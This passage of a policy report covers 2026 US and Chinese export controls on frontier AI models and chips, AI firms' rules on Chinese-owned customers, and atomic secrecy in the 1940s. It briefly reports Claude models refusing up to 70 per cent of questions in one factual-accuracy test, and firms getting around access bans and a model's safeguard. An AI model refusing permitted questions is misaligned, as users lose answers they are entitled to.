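Lutnick partly lifted the order on 26 June. The second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for Anthropic's foreign staff, and for organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees. The list contained over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026), and Lutnick could change it at any time.

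Fable 5 remained under the original order, so for four days the department allowed some organisations to use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while the safer Fable 5 stayed off for everyone. This is understandable because the department could choose who used Mythos 5, whereas Fable 5 was a product for the general public.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Indian Express (2026) quotes his three conditions, which Anthropic had agreed to meet: look for and deal with security risks in the models, work with the government on standards for these and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic said that its new filter blocked Amazon's method in over 99 per cent of cases but also stopped a larger number of harmless coding requests.

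According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The department had taken the model off the market over a supposed weakness in the old safeguards.

Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the department kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The withdrawal letter set no criteria for doing so and gave the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic had said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law with clear technical standards, but the settlement did not create such a process.

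On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The company had been building Fable 5 into its products and employed developers in Canada. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers and that no existing control category covered cloud-hosted models, as TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which removed the immediate harm and made it less likely that a judge would decide the main legal question.

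### Is hosted access an export?

The June order rested on the claim that a company exports a program when it lets foreigners use it over a network. BIS had rejected that claim for years. Mayer Brown's lawyers cite three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS answered companies' questions about how the rules applied to cloud services. BIS consistently said that remote use of software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. For rented computing capacity, it reasoned that the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology.

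The opinions fit hosted AI models well. A user in Toronto who sends Fable 5 a question receives text, while the weights and code stay on the provider's servers. But the opinions are only guidance, which BIS can revise, and BIS was not considering software that writes exploits on request when it wrote them. All three were still on BIS's website when the June letter went out, and many companies had relied on them.

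The regulations also weaken the department's case. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, which means the technology has to be revealed. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access alone is not a release. Most users of Fable 5 never see any of its inner workings.

Commerce could answer that distillation does reveal the technology. Harvard Law Review counters that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. The analogy to ordinary software is imperfect, because Chinese companies have found distillation cheap enough to do on a very large scale. But even successful distillation produces a different model and does not recover the original's weights or code. Distillation shows that hosted access can be dangerous, but not that such access falls within the existing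 definition of an export.

The department would have a better argument if it focused on the model's answers. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, points out that an answer may be controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Detailed instructions for building a missile guidance system could qualify, whether an engineer or a model wrote them. On this theory, an AI company would need a licence for some answers, and its filters would become part of its export compliance. The theory does not easily support the June order, which named the models themselves and blocked harmless answers along with dangerous ones.

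Congress has also acted as if the department lacked this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 to 22. The bill would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of items that the regulations cover. BIS had asked Congress to pass it, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The bill had not become law by December 2026, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless the outgoing Congress passes it. Even if it passed, BIS would have to write a rule specifying which models to control.

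The department's claim that hosted access is an export is therefore weak under current law, though no court has ruled on it. The claim's weakness gave Anthropic little protection in June, when it had 90 minutes to decide whether to risk criminal penalties.

### The November 2026 rules on rented chips

In November 2026, BIS addressed remote access by controlling the chips instead of the models. Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips without a licence, but they could apparently rent them in other countries, and data centres in Malaysia and Singapore had grown quickly to serve them. BIS released an interim rule against such rentals on 16 November, and it took effect three days later.

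Under the rule, a company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the centre will give certain customers more than a set amount of computing power. These are customers with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also applies to a data centre that already has the chips and later starts serving such customers.

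BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 chip scores 15,832, so the threshold is equivalent to 758 H100s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Diffusion Rule had let a customer buy more than twice as much computing power each year without a licence.

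A Chinese company can stay just under the limit with 757 H100s. That is enough to run about 11 copies of Kimi K3, at Moonshot's recommended minimum of 64 accelerators each. But the same chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 training operations. The rule therefore restricts training large models much more than running them.

Several provisions make the limit harder to avoid:

- BIS adds up the computing power that Chinese customers use across data centres that share work over a network.
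- Sellers have to obtain the data centre's checks on its own customers, including who owns them. If the centre refuses, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a violation.
- Data centres that are already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.
- Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States.

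The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers.

The rule may also affect hosted models. *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, interprets it as requiring a licence when a data centre's customers use the chips to train or supply models for Chinese companies. If so, an American AI company that serves Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary from a large data centre in Singapore might need its supplier to have a licence. It could serve the same customer from Virginia without one, because the chips there have not left the United States. For the same reason, the rule does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in an American data centre.

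BIS also claimed that much of this was already illegal. It said a 2023 rule required a licence wherever a Chinese company was the main user of a data centre's chips. It urged companies that had broken the rule to report themselves. Lawyers have questioned both this claim and the department's authority for parts of the new rule, since the department had asked Congress for power over remote access and had not received it. Its legal position is still better than in June, because Congress clearly allows BIS to control chips and set conditions on their use after export.

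A licence requirement keeps a technology from a rival only if officials refuse the licences, and Commerce had meanwhile been approving direct chip sales. Licensing records that a House committee chair released on 19 November showed that it had approved nearly 880,000 American chips for Chinese buyers as of May, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Alibaba's share was 75,000, about a hundred times the number of H100s that the new rental limit allows. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia said it had since halted shipments of the chip model concerned.

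### Proposed sanctions and new laws

Congress may reduce that discretion. In November, lawmakers were trying to attach several chip bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. The Republican Speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill.

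The Commerce Department can also add companies to the Entity List, which makes it harder for them to get chips, software and weights. On 23 November it added Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company accused of helping restricted chips reach China, and six other Southeast Asian companies. Being listed does not clearly stop a company from using a hosted model, because BIS's opinions treat that as a service, not an export.

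Treasury sanctions could close this gap. The Treasury Secretary threatened to use them after the accusations against Moonshot in July. Sanctions can forbid Americans to provide services as well as goods, and those on Russia already cover some cloud services. American AI companies could not legally sell even an ordinary account to a sanctioned Chinese rival. However, the statute behind most sanctions protects the exchange of "informational materials", and a sanctioned company might argue that a model's answers qualify.

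### What remains legal

The table gives the position for an American company in early December 2026, on the usual reading of the rules.

| Transfer | Does it need an export licence? | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a model's weights | No | None specific to AI |
| Selling a Chinese company hosted access from American data centres | No | Sanctioned customers; known work for military intelligence; answers that contain controlled technology |
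| Selling a Chinese company hosted access from data centres abroad | Possibly, above the November threshold | Commercial recommendation systems |
| Renting a Chinese company chips in the United States | No, under the November rule | Sanctioned customers; known work for military intelligence |
| Giving closed weights to a Chinese company | No AI-specific requirement since BIS deleted 4E091 | Recipients on the Entity List; military intelligence and weapons uses |

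The last row is the most surprising because American law now restricts renting 758 older chips to a Chinese company in Malaysia more clearly than it restricts giving that company the weights of a frontier model. Alibaba is on the Pentagon's 1260H list but not the Entity List, so no published rule would clearly require a licence to send it Claude's weights. Commerce would probably still stop such a transfer with an is-informed letter if it learned of the plan in time. Its legal basis would be stronger than in June, because an actual file would leave the country.

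The exceptions for military intelligence depend largely on what BIS has told the seller or what the seller knows about a new customer, which is usually little.

### China's controls

China has also moved towards controlling its models. In 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the app's American business, Beijing added algorithms to its list of restricted exports. This gave the Chinese government a say over whether the owner could include TikTok's recommendation system in a sale.

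In the summer of 2026, Beijing considered going much further by restricting foreign access to China's best models. The Commerce Ministry led talks on the idea with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*, citing Reuters, adds that the plans covered closed and open-weight models and might extend to unreleased ones. Officials also discussed limits on who could invest in AI start-ups, and proposed punishing theft or leaks of AI technology under national security law. They were partly reacting to Mythos, which they feared the United States would use to find flaws in Chinese software.

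The draft controls China published in October are narrower. They list 23 AI technologies, including language models, agents, chip designs and computing clusters. According to The Straits Times, they would cover a language model trained on "important data" if it also had at least two trillion parameters or ranked among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety. Chinese regulators define important data broadly, as information whose leak might endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety.

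A parameter count is easier to verify than training computation, because anyone with the file can read it off. But a developer could also stay under the threshold by building a model of 1.9 trillion parameters. The top-ten test would cover some smaller models. It would also make a model's legal status depend on what competitors release, so a model could need a licence one month and not the next.

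The draft treats open-weight models leniently, though it gives them less freedom than American law does. It would exempt technology already in the public domain and allow simplified procedures, such as automatic licensing, for exports of open-source AI. A new model isn't in the public domain until its developer releases it, so the government has a chance to object beforehand. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that on 22 October an account affiliated with Chinese state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas.

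The draft leaves hosted access from China uncontrolled, which agrees with BIS's old advisory opinions but contradicts its June letter. This also suits Chinese companies because they can keep their foreign customers.

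## How do AI companies decide which rivals may use their models?

As of 2026, American law leaves most decisions about access to hosted models to the companies that sell it, and the three leading companies have different rules. Anthropic refuses any company under Chinese control, wherever it operates. OpenAI and Google serve some of those companies outside mainland China and try to catch misuse. All three deal more freely with American competitors. Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's weights, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic's Claude while building models that compete with it.

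### Rules for Chinese-owned customers

| Customer | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| In mainland China | Refuses | Refuses | Does not offer the service |
| In Hong Kong | Refuses | Refuses | Serves |
| In Singapore, with a Chinese parent | Refuses if the parent owns most of it or controls it | Serves some, where it can enforce safeguards | Serves, but forbids distillation |

Until September 2025 Anthropic also decided access mainly by location, and Chinese groups avoided the restriction by opening accounts through foreign subsidiaries. It then barred any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of a region where Anthropic does not offer Claude, including companies more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. The new rule also covers customers who reach Claude through a cloud service, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic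 bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*.

Anthropic's main reason was that Beijing can compel such companies to help its intelligence services. Anthropic also said that the companies could distil its models and compete worldwide with trusted American and allied technology companies. The concern about competition is partly commercial, but the rule also cost Anthropic revenue, which an executive put in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Anthropic's annual sales were then about $5 billion, so the loss was perhaps 5 per cent.

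The rule proved hard to enforce. In July 2026 the Financial Times found that the Chinese payments company Ant had given staff Claude accounts through its Singapore entity. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had paid for personal subscriptions that its engineers used over virtual private networks to hide their location. Other companies got access through Microsoft's cloud. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* reports that Anthropic responded by looking for signs such as a computer's time zone, and by closing services that relay requests through foreign accounts. The July changes tightened enforcement but did not change the 50 per cent threshold.

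OpenAI also refuses customers in China, but told the Financial Times that "we don't think nationality alone should decide access", according to The News' *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*. It serves some Chinese-owned companies in countries where it says it can enforce its safeguards and watch for distillation. Google's reason was that skilled users easily get around geographical limits, so those limits alone don't prevent distillation.

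### The Singapore subsidiaries

On 10 July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google had confirmed supplying AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list, but the sales were legal because American export controls applied to particular companies and places, and covered neither the subsidiaries nor Singapore. The November rules on rented chips may have changed this for models that run in large data centres in Singapore.

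OpenAI said it suspended API access for Alibaba-affiliated users in June because it suspected distillation, and that it reported the activity to the US government, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units* (2026). OpenAI disclosed the suspension only after the newspaper contacted it, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*. Baidu declined to comment, and neither Alibaba nor Tencent explained how it used the services.

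The suspension somewhat supports OpenAI's approach, since its monitoring did find something. But OpenAI did not say how much Alibaba had collected by then, and a suspension cannot recover it. Alibaba's operators also got around Anthropic's stricter rule by using fraudulent accounts to reach Claude. A company determined to distill a model can evade both rules. Anthropic's rule has more effect on business done openly, since a Chinese-owned company that obeys it cannot sign a large contract or build Claude into its products.

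Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York research institute, blamed the Trump administration, which he said talked of beating China in AI but had adopted no export controls that would really slow China down, according to *OpenAI、Google賣AI模型給黑名單陸企！美遏中政策爆漏洞* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

### Who owns the customer?

Suppose a Singapore software firm applies for an account. A Shenzhen company holds 40 per cent of its shares, a Cayman Islands fund wholly owned by that company holds 30 per cent, and unconnected Singaporean investors hold the rest. The table shows what a seller would decide under three tests, and what would change if the fund sold its shares to unconnected investors while the Shenzhen company kept a right to appoint most of the software firm's directors.

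| Test | With the fund's shares | After the fund sells |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: does a Chinese company itself hold more than half? | 40 per cent, so accept | 40 per cent, so accept |
| Indirect: does it hold more than half, counting shares held through others? | 40 + 30 = 70 per cent, so refuse | 40 per cent, so accept |
| Control: can it decide what the firm does? | Yes, with 70 per cent of the votes, so refuse | Yes, through the board, so refuse |

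Anthropic applies the indirect and control tests, so it would refuse the firm in both cases. OpenAI could accept it in either.

The indirect test is less clear if the Shenzhen company owns only part of the fund, say 40 per cent. One method multiplies the stakes along the chain, so the company's share of the fund's 30 per cent stake is 12 per cent. Adding its direct stake of 40 per cent gives 52 per cent, and the seller refuses. US Treasury sanctions use another method, which counts a fund's shares in full if the parent owns at least half of the fund and otherwise ignores them. Only the direct 40 per cent then counts, and the seller accepts. Anthropic's 2025 notice does not specify a method. Its threshold of "more than 50%" also allows sales to an equal joint venture, unless the Chinese partner controls it, whereas the Commerce Department's suspended rule would cover such a venture.

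A seller can check only part of this. Anyone can buy a list of a private company's shareholders from Singapore's company register, and that list would show the Shenzhen company and the fund. If the Shenzhen company is listed on a stock exchange, its annual report may name the fund as a subsidiary. Otherwise the seller would struggle to find out who owns the fund, because the Cayman Islands does not publish that information. A private agreement about directors may not appear in any public record. Anthropic's terms require customers to help verify their identity, but a firm that wants to hide its owner can leave out the relevant document.

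The spyware industry has had the same problem for years. According to the Atlantic Council, spyware vendors set up subsidiaries in new countries to escape controls, and cross-border investment makes their real owners hard to trace. The Council recommends requiring AI resellers and business customers to disclose their ultimate owners. It also recommends tracking the directors and owners of restricted companies, who often reappear under a new company name.

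Anthropic's reworded rule, effective 12 November 2026, excludes certain entities that are incorporated, headquartered, majority-owned or controlled in unsupported regions, according to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*. Anthropic called the new wording a clarification, but it also counts shares held by individuals, whereas the 2025 notice counted only those held by companies, according to 72news.ru's *Создатель нейросети Claude запретил доступ компаниям из России* (2026). A Russian citizen who works for an independent company in a supported country may use Claude, as the-geek.ru's *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян* (2026) points out. It is less clear whether a Russian who owns such a company may use Claude, because the two Russian-language reports disagree on whether an owner's citizenship counts.

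Anthropic also checks some people's identity documents, with uneven results. One user said Anthropic approved their account on 31 October, then reviewed it again on 12 November and closed it. Others kept their accounts after showing Chinese passports, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). A passport doesn't show who owns the holder's employer. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* explains that the privacy policy that introduced broader checks in July did not apply to business accounts. The policy therefore did little to enforce an ownership rule for companies.

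Customers whom one company turns away can often go to another. The Information describes a co-founder of a Beijing start-up who lost access to Claude Code the week Anthropic announced its identity checks. By the weekend he was using OpenAI's Codex, a similar coding tool. OpenAI also bars customers in China but did not ask for identification.

### Contract bans on building competitors

American rivals can usually buy an account, but the contract limits what they may do with it. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product, train a competing model or help anyone else do so, unless Anthropic approves. Read literally, the ban covers far more than distillation. A rival's engineer would violate it by asking Claude to fix a bug in a competing chatbot.

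OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to develop competing models. A more detailed policy, in force since 20 November 2026, bans using OpenAI's models to make training tasks, score or correct another model's answers, or select training data for a competing model. The ban also covers companies that hire someone else to do the work. Services that pass customers' requests directly to OpenAI's models now need its permission, according to Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026). The permission requirement may help most with hidden customers, since OpenAI otherwise sees only the intermediary.

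These contracts entitle AI companies to little compensation if a rival breaks them. Anthropic's terms exclude claims for lost profits and limit most damages to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. On that wording, a rival that spent $1 million on Claude and used it to build a successful competitor would owe at most $1 million. Anthropic could still suspend the account at once and ask a court to order the rival to stop.

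Anthropic has cut off American customers too. In June 2025 it withdrew most of its direct supply to Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. An Anthropic co-founder said that selling Claude to OpenAI would be odd. Windsurf's customers lost a service because of a purchase that OpenAI never completed. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI, saying that OpenAI's engineers had broken the terms by using Anthropic's coding tools. It promised to keep providing access for safety tests and for comparing the two companies' models.

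American competition law generally lets a company choose its customers and refuse competitors. The legal risk is higher if a dominant company stops supplying a rival to exclude it from the market, or if competitors agree on whom to refuse. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can each ban Alibaba's subsidiaries, but a joint decision to do so might count as an illegal boycott.

### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

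Microsoft has much more of OpenAI's technology than an ordinary customer gets. It began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and now builds its own models as well. In 2024 it named OpenAI as a competitor in its annual report. The two companies set out new terms in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised and Microsoft's stake came to about 27 per cent:

- Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. These include the weights and the code for running and fine-tuning the models.
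- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end earlier, in 2030 or when an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), whichever comes first. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.
- Microsoft may pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it uses OpenAI's technology to do so before the panel has confirmed AGI, its models must stay within limits on computing power. The companies did not publish the limits, but said they were well above what the leading models of the time had needed.

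In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and agreed that OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft keeps its rights under the licence until 2032.

OpenAI cannot switch off a model that Microsoft runs on its own machines. When OpenAI's board briefly dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said Microsoft had the rights and the staff to continue without OpenAI. The licence therefore protects Microsoft's business if OpenAI fails. The contract protects OpenAI, and so does Microsoft's shareholding, because Microsoft would lose money if it damaged OpenAI. Neither company has this kind of protection with an adversary-linked buyer, whose government might care more about the model than the investment.

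Competition authorities looked at the partnership because it could give Microsoft influence over a rival without a takeover. In March 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft did not control OpenAI's commercial policy, so it did not open a merger investigation. In a January 2025 report, US Federal Trade Commission staff were more concerned that such partnerships can give cloud companies access to AI developers' sensitive technical and business information. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods are a clear example of such access.

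### Claude on rivals' clouds

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude through their cloud services, and earn money from it even though it competes with their own models. Many businesses already keep their data with one of the three, so they can add Claude without signing up with a new supplier.

These deals differ in what the rival holds. For its Bedrock service, Amazon copies a supplier's model into accounts that Amazon staff run. The supplier cannot access those accounts or see customers' requests. This keeps customers' secrets from Anthropic, but Anthropic then depends on Amazon to notice misuse. When Microsoft added Claude to its Foundry service in November 2025, the model ran on Anthropic's infrastructure, and Microsoft handled customers' access and billing. Anthropic therefore kept the model's weights from Microsoft, although Microsoft could still learn which customers were buying.

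Anthropic tries to apply the same rules through every seller. A published version of its terms for Google's cloud (Anthropic, 2024) bans customers from training competing models and from using Claude in unsupported regions. But the ban depends heavily on the reseller's checks, as the Chinese companies that reached Claude through Microsoft's cloud show. A reseller has a reason to be lenient, because it earns money from the customer, while Anthropic bears much of the loss if the customer copies Claude.

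### Sharing for security and safety tests

Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which included competitors from the start. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the partners it announced in April 2026, along with Apple, Nvidia, security companies and the bank JPMorgan Chase. OpenAI was not on the list. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

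Anthropic had good reason to include the three rivals, because their operating systems, browsers and cloud services have billions of users. Excluding them would have made it harder to find flaws in that software before attackers did. The rivals received hosted access for defensive work, with no right to copy the model, but they still got an early look at what a competitor's strongest unreleased model could do.

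Anthropic's choice of partners also affected competition in other industries. A security company with Mythos Preview could find flaws that a competitor without it would miss, and a bank with the model could repair its systems sooner than banks without it. Anthropic had to restrict the number of partners to limit the danger, but choosing them gave it some power over markets in which it doesn't compete.

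OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged less when they tested each other's models in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models over an API, with some safeguards outside the models relaxed, and they published the results that August. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more but made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude or o3 to help with simulated misuse.

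Neither company received the other's weights. The main risk was that each would learn the other's weaknesses and use them in its marketing, but the public already had access to the models. Competition law is unlikely to prevent such testing, as long as the companies don't use it to agree on prices, release dates or customers.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 charter makes the most ambitious promise to help a rival. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start assisting it. The aim is to prevent a race late in AGI development that leaves no time for safety precautions. The charter suggests that this commitment would typically apply once the other project has a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

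OpenAI's charter does not define assistance, which might mean anything from publishing safety research to handing over model weights, computers and staff. OpenAI would decide for itself whether the other project's values were good enough and how close that project was to AGI. It could also argue that its own work was still ahead, or at least level. Stopping competing would be very costly for a company with large debts to investors and data-centre operators, and no rival could easily force it to stop.

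OpenAI could legally leave the market on its own. Agreeing with a competitor to stop competing would be much riskier, because American law treats most deals to divide or abandon a market as illegal, whatever their purpose. If OpenAI transferred its weights and staff through a merger, competition authorities could review and perhaps block the deal. The promise would therefore probably need government approval to work as written, and the companies would have little time to wait for it.

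### Who should choose?

The Atlantic Council argues that leaving companies to identify dangerous customers is already failing, because each company has its own safeguards and Chinese groups can go to whichever one lets them in. Companies also have a conflict of interest. They may overlook who owns a buyer in order to make a sale, or cite security when they refuse a customer for fear of competition. A customer refused by mistake may have no independent body to appeal to.

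Chinese developers object to access that someone else can withdraw. Fortune (2026) reports that after the June 2026 order against Anthropic, Knowledge Atlas, which makes the Z.ai models, wrote that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people". The company benefits from this argument because it offers open-weight models as the alternative. But hospitals and businesses outside the United States also worry about depending on a service that could stop suddenly.

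Governments may have intelligence that companies lack about a buyer's real owners, and they can bind every seller at once, which stops customers moving to the least careful one. Their rules can also spare companies from coordinating refusals among themselves, which could break competition law. In 2026 the White House considered approving which organisations could join AI companies' trusted-partner programmes, under a cybersecurity initiative called Gold Eagle, according to Webull.

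The US government's record that year was a weak argument for letting it decide which rivals may use AI models. The June order was abrupt and its legal basis was weak. When the Commerce Department's export bureau published its rule on rented chips in November, it said the Treasury had written the rule at the direction of the National Security Council. Christopher Padilla, a former senior Commerce official, called that unprecedented. UA.News' *US restricts Chinese firms’ remote access to AI chips* reported that President Trump had also said the Commerce Secretary might have delayed restricting the data centre company Megaspeed to avoid escalating tensions with China. Officials who control access can trade it in a negotiation or withhold it to punish a company they dislike.

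Governments and companies could divide the work of screening customers. Governments are better placed to set a single ownership test, require customers to disclose their owners and hear appeals. Companies have the logs and can act within minutes when an approved customer starts to misuse a model. This system would still need a published standard for refusing a customer, which the United States did not have in early December 2026.

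## What does atomic secrecy in the 1940s show?

In 1939 a few physicists had to decide, without any law to guide them, whether to keep a dangerous discovery from hostile governments. Over the next decade the United States and its allies tried most of the options that people now discuss for AI. They withheld research, shared it with an ally, kept it from the Soviet Union, published an official account and then stopped sharing with the ally. The Soviet Union still tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Spies helped, but for most of those four years a shortage of uranium and working plants held the Soviet project back more than the lack of a design did.

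### Szilard's campaign to stop publication

At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin found that a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, could split a uranium nucleus. This process, fission, releases energy. If it also released enough new neutrons, they could split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which might generate electricity or power a bomb.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about an atomic bomb since 1933. Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) how Szilard patented the idea of a chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In February 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the main French group. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration*, a collection of memoirs, that he wanted physicists in Britain, France and America to discuss the subject privately and publish nothing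 if fission released neutrons. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought a chain reaction unlikely and answered "Nuts!" when Szilard asked him for secrecy.

By mid-March, groups in Paris and New York had found the neutrons, and the Paris group published. Szilard and his friends then proposed a more formal scheme. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a rival laboratory in Washington agreed to hold back its papers, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr cooperated despite his doubts.

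Joliot-Curie refused in early April. He believed in open science, and he expected someone else to publish if he did not. Losing the credit could also have cost his group the money it needed to develop nuclear power. He and his colleagues doubted that circulating papers privately would keep them out of Germany and the Soviet Union. The request also looked weak because it came from two refugees with no official backing.

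*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth, 1945), the US government's history, attributed the French group's refusal to a letter in the American journal *Physical Review*. Weart, who had access to the group's papers, traced the refusal partly to a news agency report that wrongly said Americans had already published the French discovery.

On 22 April the French published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and both countries began official research.

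OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Energy Department history, recounts that self-censorship largely collapsed after this refusal. Szilard tried again in 1940, when the war had made other physicists more willing. Two results that he helped to keep out of print were especially important:

- Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use cheap graphite to slow them down, as a chain reaction in natural uranium requires. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but a senior colleague at Columbia took Szilard's side.
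- Louis Turner at Princeton had worked out that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that might itself undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it.

In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a paper by two Californian physicists who had carried out the first step of Turner's process without seeing its connection to weapons. Protests came from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then set up a committee, without government involvement, to check fission papers for American journals. Within weeks it controlled the publication of fission research across the country.

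The graphite result is the best evidence that scientific secrecy worked. German physicists measured carbon's absorption themselves, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart judges that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But Germany's project also lacked an industrial base, which better graphite data would not have provided. The historian David Holloway, in Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), cites an estimate that the project employed only about 1,000 people. When the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked in 1942 what resources the physicists needed, Werner Heisenberg named a very small sum.

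### What the silence gave away

The ban on publishing also gave outsiders a clue that secret work was under way. In early 1942 Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics. He concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. Readers of *Time* could have made a similar guess from its report that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because so little new research was free of secrecy.

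Flerov's letter may not have been decisive. According to a 1995 review of Holloway's history in The New York Review of Books, Soviet intelligence already had better evidence, including news of German work and a copy of the British government's Maud Report. The July 1941 report concluded that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb. It reached Moscow in October 1941 through John Cairncross, a Soviet spy in London, but nobody acted on it for nearly a year. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and the head of the secret police, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected that the British had planted the document.

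Soviet physicists could also use what Western physicists had published before the ban. Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in England, had published a general method for calculating the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. He had wondered whether he should publish it. In 1941, two physicists in Leningrad used his method to calculate that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of material.

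### Sharing with Britain

Britain was ahead in atomic research in 1941. That summer it gave American scientists the Maud Report, which helped persuade President Roosevelt to explore building an atomic bomb. America's Manhattan Project soon became far larger than the British effort, and the Americans began to withhold information. In February 1943 Churchill was asking Roosevelt's adviser Harry Hopkins to resume cooperation, according to the State Department's *List of papers*.

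Roosevelt and Churchill settled the dispute in the *Quebec Agreement* (1943). Each country promised never to use the bomb against the other, and to obtain the other's consent before using it on anyone else or telling a third country about it. Churchill also gave up any claim to commercial benefits beyond what the president considered fair. The agreement set three levels of access:

- Members of a joint policy committee and their immediate technical advisers could discuss everything.
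- Scientists could exchange ideas freely with those in the other country working on the same part of the project.
- Information about building and running large plants required a separate arrangement each time, with the committee's approval.

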